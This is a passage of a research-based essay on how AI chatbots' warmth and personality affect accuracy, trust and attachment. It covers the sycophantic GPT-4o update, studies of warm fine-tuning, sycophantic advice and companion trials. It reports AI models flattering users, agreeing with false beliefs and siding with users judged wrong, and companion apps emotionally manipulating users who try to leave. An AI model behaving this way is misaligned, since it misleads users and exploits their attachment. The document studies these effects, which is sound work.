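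A company can change an AI's character much faster than a conversation can, and for all users at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a return to the previous version that took about a day.

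OpenAI had combined several changes that looked beneficial separately. One was to reward the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which can encourage sycophancy. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the new version.

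The testers, going on a vague impression of character, had noticed something that the measurements missed. This supports the defenders of trait words, but a company can easily overrule an impression that nobody can state precisely, as OpenAI did here. The company now says it will treat personality problems as grounds for stopping a release.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, all under the same name. A saver who had tested GPT-4o on 200 invented cases in March could not have known that her results might be out of date on 25 April. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

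### The loss of GPT-4o

In early August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and cut off most users' access to the older model. Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, as The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* recounts, and OpenAI made GPT-4o available again. OpenAI (2026) explains that some paying customers had asked for more time and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The company used their feedback in designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though some business customers kept it in custom chatbots until 3 April. At the time of the withdrawal, 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, which could be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

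The best evidence of how users reacted comes from a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, which Boles describes. They analysed 54,861 posts on Reddit forums devoted to Replika and ChatGPT, from the 30 days before and after a major change to each. ChatGPT moved to GPT-5, and Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic role-play in February 2023 after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about children.

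| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Erotic role-play removed without warning | GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o after advance publicity |
| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about loss of an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also became more common. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The reaction was stronger for Replika, which people use mainly for intimacy. But the comparison can't show that intimacy was the reason, since Replika also removed a feature outright, without warning.

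The last row covers only posts that already expressed the loss of an attachment, and counts terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". It does not mean that a fifth of Replika's users became ill. The researchers had no clinical assessments, and people who post on Reddit about a chatbot are likely to be unusually heavy users. The percentages are also shares of posts, not people, so they would rise if contented users stayed silent while unhappy ones posted several times a day. De Freitas expects the average user to react less strongly than these posters did.

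*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review, reports that negative posts about Replika stayed above their earlier level for nearly a month after a change to the app. In a survey soon after that change, users who felt that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. This links the distress to the loss of a particular character, though people who were already unhappy may also have been more likely to see a change. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, finds that the evidence does not establish dependency on companions as a clinical disorder. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that distress may be an expected response to the sudden withdrawal of a support service, and partly a matter of consumer protection. Trials, such as the British one that looked at separation distress,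 could show how often such distress occurs outside online forums.

### What the users had noticed, and what they had assumed

The protesters were right that ChatGPT's behaviour had changed. Kirgis and colleagues graded flattery, escalation, harmful advice and the reinforcement of delusions on the ChatGPT website. After weighting each instance by severity, they found three times as much of this behaviour per exchange from ChatGPT-4o as from ChatGPT-5. The April update is a better test of whether users notice real changes in how the system usually behaves, because users may have read about GPT-5 in advance and seen the coldness they expected. OpenAI had not announced the April update, and feedback from users still helped to reveal the problem within days.

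They had not necessarily understood it, since a person can correctly perceive that a companion is always on their side without seeing that it would take anyone's side. The simulated users in that audit held delusional or conspiratorial beliefs, and some of what a real user in that position would have experienced as warmth was agreement with false beliefs. For such a user, the move to GPT-5 removed a comfort and some of the risk, though ChatGPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per exchange.

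It is harder to tell from users' posts whether they had also wrongly believed the character would last. Grief does not prove that they expected permanence, because people also grieve for elderly dogs whose deaths they expected. Some users clearly know that a company can change their companion. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, identifies coping with updates and loss as one of six main themes. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who write instructions to preserve a companion's behaviour or move it to another company's system. These users treat the character as able to outlast a particular model. They may be partly right, but instructions can only bring out what the new model can and will play.

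The clearest example of reading too much into a companion's personality is the Replika users who took the end of erotic role-play as a romantic rejection. The company had made the decision under pressure from a regulator, but they explained it as a change of heart in the companion. The same mistake would lead someone to rely on a promise like Qwen's to "be with you forever". However devoted a persona is, its availability next year depends on the company's costs, legal position and plans for new models. OpenAI designed GPT-5.1 partly to satisfy people who missed GPT-4o, but removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after removing GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

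A model can also behave differently under the same name. Kirgis and colleagues compared two tests of ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's interface for software developers. In August 2025, harmful behaviours outnumbered good ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting help, by about ten to one. In October, under the same model name, good behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by a wide margin. For ChatGPT-4o, the developer interface also produced nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as the website did in the same period. A published test may therefore describe neither the version a customer uses nor the one available two months later.

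Companion users tend to notice an update because they care about tone, and changes in tone are easy to detect. Someone who uses a chatbot for financial advice may miss one. If an update made the system more likely to recommend a single volatile asset but kept its measured phrasing, each conversation would sound as careful as before, and the saver would discover the change only by repeating her test.

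## Does a friendly manner make an AI look more reliable than it is?

A saver would probably notice if an update made her chatbot friendlier, but not if it also made the answers less accurate. If friendliness reduced accuracy and also made people trust chatbots more, their trust would grow as the answers got worse. Researchers have mostly studied the two effects separately. They have good evidence, though from older models, that training a model to sound warm makes it less accurate. The evidence that warmth makes people rely on a chatbot more is weaker and mixed.

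### Training models to sound warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) is the study behind the University of Oxford's announcement about friendly chatbots. The researchers started with 3,667 replies from conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to be warmer, with more empathy, informality and validation, under instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. The researchers then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and two sizes of Llama. To confirm that the training had made the models warmer, they used a program that checks whether a text is more likely to follow words like "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

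Each model and its warm version answered questions from four sets. The researchers chose sets with clear right answers, on subjects where a wrong answer could do harm.

| Question set | What it tests | Questions | Rise in errors after retraining (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge, with exam questions reworded as questions about a relative | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 500 | 8.4 |
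| Disinfo | Resistance to promoting conspiracy theories | 125 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General factual knowledge | 500 | 4.9 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the question set. Retraining raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points, or about 74 more wrong answers per 1,000, after adjusting for differences between models and question sets.

They also added to each question a sentence about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model or what was at stake. In other runs they added a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both kinds of model made more mistakes when the user stated a false belief, but the increase was larger for the warm ones.

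| What the user's message contained | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) | Extra wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 | 74 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.24 | 52 |
| Sadness | 11.9 | 119 |
| A false belief | 11 | 110 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 | 121 |

Agreeing with the user explains only some of the 110 extra errors. In the same analysis, the warm models made about 68 extra errors per 1,000 even when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion, so the user's false belief accounts for roughly 40 of the 110.

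The article's summary reports that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points above the originals, a much larger increase than the average of 7.43. The article doesn't explain the difference. The range can't refer to the averages for the four question sets, because the highest of those is 8.6. It probably describes the worst combinations of model, question set and message, such as a weaker model answering a sad user who holds a false belief. For an ordinary question, 74 extra wrong answers per 1,000 is the better estimate, while 100 to 300 is closer to the worst case.

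All these figures compare a model with its own warm version. They don't show that a friendly chatbot makes more mistakes than a terse one from another company, which may run on a worse model.

### Other explanations for the errors

Retraining can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked the warm models for general damage. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A company that ran only these tests before releasing a friendlier chatbot would probably find nothing wrong.

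The warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The most informative check was to retrain three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons. Retraining alone therefore did not cause the warm models' extra errors.

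Many operators instruct a model to be friendly rather than retraining it. When Ibrahim and colleagues did this with three models, accuracy often fell too, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after retraining. When the user stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama.

To explain why a model's tone affects its accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns from human text learns the two together. The persona selection model implies much the same, since warm replies are evidence of a character who spares people's feelings.

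Another possibility is that GPT-4o softened some corrections when it rewrote the replies, despite its instructions. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. If it did soften them, the models learned partly from worse answers and not just from a warmer tone. Either way, a company that retrained a model like this would get a less accurate product, but the problem might be easier to fix if the examples were at fault. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but say it is an open question whether that would preserve both qualities.

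### Newer models

All five models date from 2024, and companies have since released far more capable ones, so the figure of 74 extra errors per 1,000 may be too high for a current product. It may also be too low for a product whose users often bring up their feelings. Two papers from autumn 2026 are relevant to whether the problem persists, but neither includes an updated figure.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight widely used models. An AI system played a user who kept pressing for agreement over five messages, in 500 scenarios about subjects such as health, work and relationships. Another AI system gave each conversation one score for sycophancy and another for how well the replies acknowledged the user's feelings. In one of the paper's examples, a team lead is angry that a colleague missed a deadline and believes it was deliberate. A good reply acknowledges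 the anger and still points out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. A reply can fail by endorsing the accusation or by correcting it coldly.

Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give in to the user. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed them to put accuracy first, they became less sycophantic, but most also became colder. So it is still hard to make current models both warm and unsycophantic, at least with a simple instruction. However, the scenarios were deliberately difficult. The researchers wrote two versions of each and, where they could, kept one that another model had already failed. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary conversations. The study also tested how models respond to pressure from users, not how their factual accuracy changes when a developer makes them warmer.

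*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) replies directly to Ibrahim and colleagues. It compares their blanket instruction to be warm with instructions that ask for different amounts of warmth, or for a tone that suits the context. It argues that developers should ask when warmth is appropriate rather than whether models should be warm. This is a fair objection to treating all warmth alike. For example, someone who mentions a bereavement while asking for the dose of a medicine needs sympathy and a precise answer, and a model could in principle provide both.

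### What people say about trust and risk

Experiments on trust in chatbots measure different things. In some, participants report how much they trust a chatbot, which is stated trust. Others measure reliance by recording whether participants check the chatbot's answers or adopt them. These measures can differ, because a person can call a chatbot trustworthy and still check all its answers.

Warmth raises stated trust, but competence raises it much more. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports on 115 people, mostly students, who had more than 2,000 exchanges with a chatbot running on Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence independently, instructing it to show a low, medium or high level of each. Going from low to high competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point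 scale. The same change in warmth raised it by 0.6 points, nearly all of it between low and medium. Warmth also made the chatbot seem more human, by 1.3 points, while competence had no significant effect on this.

Kadambi and colleagues found that a friendly tone seemed to add about as much trust when the chatbot performed badly as when it performed well, though with 58 participants the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The result suggests that participants treated warmth as a separate reason for trust, even when they could see that the answers were poor.

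A much larger experiment found no direct effect of humanlike design on trust. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had either a human name, David, or a code number, either a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, and either a friendly or a machine-like writing style. Participants' trust in the adviser's competence and goodwill did not differ significantly across the eight combinations. This may be because the cues were weak. They explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human the adviser seemed, mostly through the writing style and hardly at all through the name.

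People who saw the adviser as more human trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for trust in its goodwill. But the researchers had not assigned people to see it as human. Someone who likes and trusts chatbots in general may also be more likely to see them as human, so the correlations can't show that seeming human causes trust.

Reani and colleagues measured perceived risk by asking participants how risky it would be to follow the recommendation, and these results are just as hard to interpret. Participants who saw the adviser as more human had more confidence in its competence, and those with more confidence saw less risk. Through this link with confidence, each extra point of human-likeness was associated with a fall in perceived risk of 0.09 points on a seven-point scale among people who knew little about finance, and 0.06 among those who knew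 a lot. But apart from this link through confidence, each extra point was also associated with a rise of 0.16 among the knowledgeable participants, which more than cancelled the fall. The article's summary states that trust in the adviser's goodwill also lowered perceived risk, but in the results it was associated with slightly higher risk or made no clear difference. Nobody in the experiment invested any money, so it did not measure reliance.

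Some users say they would accept less accuracy in exchange for a humanlike manner. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) reports a survey in which 173 Americans compared ChatGPT with Google for finding information. On a five-point scale, people who used both every day rated ChatGPT's trustworthiness at 4.3, while people who used only Google daily rated it at 3.5. Those who used both also leaned towards agreeing that they would prefer ChatGPT because it is humanlike, "despite incorrect or misleading information" (3.5 against 2.7). The survey doesn't show whether the humanlike manner won their trust or whether people who already trusted ChatGPT came to like its manner. It is also easier to agree to this trade-off in a questionnaire than to accept a wrong answer about one's own health.

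### Whether people check the answers

The same three researchers later ran an experiment closer to everyday reliance, reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and by design three suggestions were right and three were wrong. Half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The others had a warm one that gave the same answers but added emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the subject further. Everyone could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

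Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked or on how many questions they got right, either overall or when the chatbot was wrong. Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that users agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers (p = 0.030). If half the users of the neutral chatbot accepted a particular wrong answer, about two-thirds of the users of the warm one would. The data are consistent with anything from almost no increase in the odds to nearly a fourfold increase. The researchers also tested several outcomes, so one result this strong could be due to chance.

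People could agree with more wrong answers without getting more questions wrong because three of the four options for each question were incorrect. A participant who would otherwise have picked a different wrong option scored no worse by adopting the chatbot's. The drop in accuracy may also have been real but too small to detect with 199 participants.

Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth increased agreement specifically when the chatbot was wrong, but their figures give little support for this distinction. When the chatbot was right, the estimated effect was nearly as large and only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). A simpler reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot whatever it suggested. Whether that helps or harms them overall depends on how often the chatbot is right.

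The experiment may understate the effect of warmth, because participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm one. The difference in warmth between a terse search tool and a companion someone has talked to for months would be much greater. But participants earned only 10 pence for a correct answer, and people may check more carefully when their savings are at stake.

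### Advice that takes the user's side

A warm manner and agreement with the user often come together, but they can have different effects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and reported that the models did so 49% more often than people. That wording makes the gap sound smaller than it was. On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives the difference as 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which made up less than a third of a typical model's replies to those questions.

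The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the community had judged that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The rate ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the article, reports that the models could answer these posts only with a verdict. This left no room for a friendly tone, so a model can be sycophantic without sounding warm. The tests ran from March to August 2025, and current models may score differently.

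Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects of such advice. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table shows how people who received sycophantic advice differed on seven-point scales from those who did not.

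| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real dispute, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

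"Repair" here means apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

Participants nevertheless preferred the advice that took their side. They rated its quality 9–15% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use the same model again. They also trusted its ability 6–8% more and its integrity 6–9% more. Many called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair", and according to the earlier version of the article, such remarks were about equally common whichever model people had used. The same preference probably helped make OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o sycophantic.

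The experiments had no neutral adviser. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the other version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The results therefore compare an adviser that always supports the user with one that always condemns them. A balanced adviser would probably fall somewhere between. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured what people intended shortly after reading the advice, not whether they later made peace.

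Tone made no significant difference to participants' belief that they were right or their willingness to make amends. A neutral, machine-like reply that took their side influenced them about as much as a warm one. Participants trusted the model's integrity more when its advice was sycophantic than when it wasn't, but the gap was smaller when the replies were warm, possibly because people forgive criticism more readily when it comes in a friendly tone. If so, warmth could help an honest adviser keep a user's trust, and a developer who removed it to stop users reading too much into it would lose that benefit.

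### When errors and trust rise together

Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that people can trust an AI more when its advice is worse. In the imagined disputes, people put more trust in the replies that contradicted the community's judgement. But it was agreement that earned this trust, and it did so in a neutral tone too. Yazan and colleagues cite a second direct test, which concerns manner more closely. In this experiment, by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more although its guidance was objectively worse. Extroversion is not quite warmth, but a saver could easily mistake either for competence.

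For warmth itself, the link is mostly an inference from separate experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the accuracy of warm models but not how people responded to the models' mistakes. *The Decision to Verify* fixed the number of mistakes in advance, so its warm chatbot was no less accurate than the neutral one.

A rough calculation shows how much the two effects could matter together. Suppose a neutral chatbot gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and its users accept half of the wrong answers, or 100. With the average increase that Ibrahim and colleagues found, a warm version would get 274 wrong. If users were no more trusting, they would accept 137 of those. If warmth also doubled the odds of acceptance, they would accept about 183. That doubling is uncertain, so the total could be anywhere from about 140 to 220. The starting figures are invented, and the two effects come from different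 models and kinds of question, so the calculation only illustrates the risk. To measure it, researchers would have to give people either the original model or its warm version, leave the answers unedited, and count how many wrong ones people acted on.

The users who may be most at risk are also missing from this evidence. Warm models made the most extra errors when users were sad or held false beliefs, which is common in conversations with companions. But Kadambi and colleagues excluded people with psychiatric disorders, and Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts for the live chats to avoid distressing participants. These precautions were reasonable, but they leave us unable to tell whether sad users check a warm chatbot's answers more or less than other people do.

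## Does treating an AI companion as someone do harm or good?

People who use a chatbot for company often care less about its accuracy than about how the conversations leave them feeling. Some researchers similarly judge the habit of treating a chatbot as someone by its effects on people, and set aside whether the chatbot has a mind.

### Judging the habit by its effects

Suppose a widower tells a chatbot about his day every evening, believing that it listens. He may be wrong, but if he feels calmer and sees his friends as often as before, it is hard to say how the mistake has hurt him. If he stops seeing his friends, he is worse off even if the chatbot does listen.

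In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that attachment to a companion is not a problem in itself. He draws on attachment theory, which explains how people seek safety from those they are close to. Reliable support tends to produce a secure attachment, which helps people cope with the rest of life, while unreliable support tends to make them anxious and clingy. A companion app is available at any hour and rarely criticises anyone, so in principle it could provide reliable support.

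The best evidence for a benefit comes from experiments on loneliness by De Freitas and colleagues. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube videos. The relief seemed to come mainly from feeling heard. It lasted through a week of daily use but did not build up across sessions. De Freitas also cites a less favourable study, in which texting a companion daily reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer, though participants had briefly met the peer beforehand.

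Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, treat human likeness as something a designer can adjust. They criticise researchers for concentrating on its risks, and they point to uses in teaching, medical consultations and psychiatric care. Their framework covers cues in how a system looks, uses language, behaves and appears to reason. They argue that the right degree of human likeness depends on the system's purpose and abilities, and may be well short of the maximum. A companion may need many cues, whereas a program that completes lines of code needs few.

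This approach usefully replaces a dispute about machine minds with questions that a trial can answer, and it gives weight to what users report. But Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion*, object that treating chatbots as social entities is conceptually misleading and potentially risky, especially for vulnerable people. Someone who cares only about effects can ignore the conceptual objection but not the risk. The harm from a false belief may also come late. The widower could draw comfort for a year from thinking that his companion is loyal, then lose that comfort when the companion is updated.

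De Freitas himself describes a harm that depends on treating the companion as someone. An audit of five companion platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave a conversation, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" In a test on the general public, these tactics kept people talking longer. De Freitas thinks they work by making users feel responsible for the chatbot, so that leaving means giving up comfort and abandoning someone in need. If he is right, the tactics should work better on people who are more attached, but that still needs testing.

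### A trial with five levels of friendliness

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the same chatbot seeks a relationship with users more or less strongly. In the paper, a relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, displays emotion, claims to have had personal experiences, confides in the user and shows an interest in them. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

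They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity while it wrote. To find the right numbers, they collected thousands of pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and one avoiding it. They then adjusted the list until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. In symbols,

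$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

where $h$ is the activity at one layer of the network, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model, Llama 3.1 70B, behaved as it normally does. At 1 it was warm and sociable, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

Telling the model to be friendly would have been easier than steering it, but users can undo an instruction by asking for a different style. When simulated users did this, models following instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

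The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults who matched the population on age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each to one of the five versions. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 finished. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss their emotional lives or UK policy, and gave half a model that remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

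The table compares people who had either relationship-seeking version with people who had either relationship-avoiding one.

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
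| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |

Participants who had a relationship-seeking chatbot saw it more as a friend and felt sadder when the week's conversations ended, but they did not find it more useful. Reliance, which combines acting on the chatbot's advice with wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions, depended more on the topic than on the chatbot's friendliness. People who discussed their emotional lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy.

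The change in beliefs about consciousness was small, and most participants still thought AI was not conscious. But the questions were about AI in general, so a month with one friendly chatbot changed what people thought about other AI systems too. A single session had no detectable effect on this belief a month later.

Participants also misjudged how personalised the chatbot was, apparently because they took friendliness as a sign that it knew them. Among those whose model had no memory of past conversations, people with relationship-seeking versions rated the chatbot 13 points higher for personalisation than people with relationship-avoiding ones.

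Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5, and people liked the most relationship-seeking version less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the unease people feel about robots that look almost human. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased over time. The typical 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to the cold end of the scale. Later models may be more or less relationship-seeking.

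The steering vector changed the chatbot's manner and also how sycophantic it was. In the researchers' tests of the model, sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some participants may therefore have felt understood because the chatbot agreed with them. Because the trial varied these behaviours together, it cannot separate the effect of jokes from that of flattery.

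### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience, which means enjoying it, and wanting it, which means being driven to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but people can want something without liking it. A person may keep checking a social media feed that stopped being fun months ago. In severe addictions, people pursue something they no longer enjoy even though it is ruining their lives.

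Kirk and colleagues found that in the first conversation, people rated relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had tired of the relationship-seeking chatbots and partly because they had come to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster among people with more relationship-seeking versions, while feelings of connection and understanding declined.

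The researchers also looked at individuals, measuring liking by engagement and likeability, and wanting by end-of-week sadness. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency formation. This pattern was more common among people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot, with about one more case for every 23 people who used one instead of a relationship-avoiding chatbot. When people also discussed their emotional lives, as many users of companion apps do, there was about one more case for every 11 people.

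"Dependency" is a strong word for this. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and some of it may be ordinary regret at the end of a pleasant routine. Being sad that something is over is also not quite the same as craving it. The pattern describes which way people's ratings moved, so someone could show it without losing control of their use or neglecting the rest of their life.

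The researchers also tested behaviour, because ratings can mislead. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. People who had used the chatbot for a month were about twice as likely to do this as people who had used it for one session, but the researchers had not assigned people to these groups at random. The behavioural evidence is less clear than the ratings, because the friendly versions did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than the cold ones, as many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

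### What a month of company did for well-being

If the attachment people formed in the British trial did them good, they should have ended the month less lonely or less anxious. They completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being before and after the trial. The researchers combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score.

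Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to either. For emotional health, the estimated difference was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so any average effect was probably tiny. People felt slightly better right after talking to a friendly version than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank during the month. This fits the evidence De Freitas cites, in which companions relieved loneliness for a while but the benefit did not grow.

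People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. The gap of 0.06 standard deviations would move a typical person from the middle of the population to about the 48th percentile, which few would notice. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed their feelings were no worse off, while those who discussed policy were slightly better off. This comparison is weaker because the groups were not randomly assigned, but it suggests that the emotional conversations did no harm and that people who had them missed the small benefit of discussing policy.

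AI companionship may still be useful despite these results. Everyone in the month-long trial talked to a chatbot, so the main comparison would have found no difference if the friendly and cold versions had helped people equally. The participants were also paid members of the general public, and many may not have been lonely enough to benefit much. To test whether an AI companion is better than none, researchers need a comparison group that does something other than talk to a chatbot.

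### Replika or word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or, as a control, to play word games such as Wordle, for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the study.

On average, Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The chatbot group reported a greater wish for company, support and someone to talk to after one and two weeks, but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people, but the questions did not specify people. A wish for company can also be either healthy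 or a sign of an unmet need.

People differed in how they saw the chatbot, which the averages did not show. Those who began with a stronger wish to connect attributed more feeling, consciousness and other human qualities to Replika (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness at the start had almost no correlation with this (0.03). This makes sense because a lonely person may have stopped seeking company, while someone with plenty of friends may still want to talk.

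People who saw Replika as more human also reported larger effects on their social lives (0.52), mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the wish to connect leads people to see the chatbot as human, which in turn increases its effect on their relationships. They estimated these two links at 0.54 and 0.30. Their product, 0.16, is more than half of the total association of 0.29 between the wish to connect and the reported effect.

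This calculation assumes that the researchers have the order of causes right. But as in Reani and colleagues' experiment, people were not assigned to see the chatbot as human, and some may have come to see it that way because they enjoyed the conversations. A general habit of giving strong answers could also explain part of the link, since people who attributed more human qualities to the word games reported larger social effects from those too (0.33). People's belief that a companion has improved their friendships is also weaker evidence than an actual improvement, and those who saw Replika as more human did not score differently on the separate questionnaire about social health.

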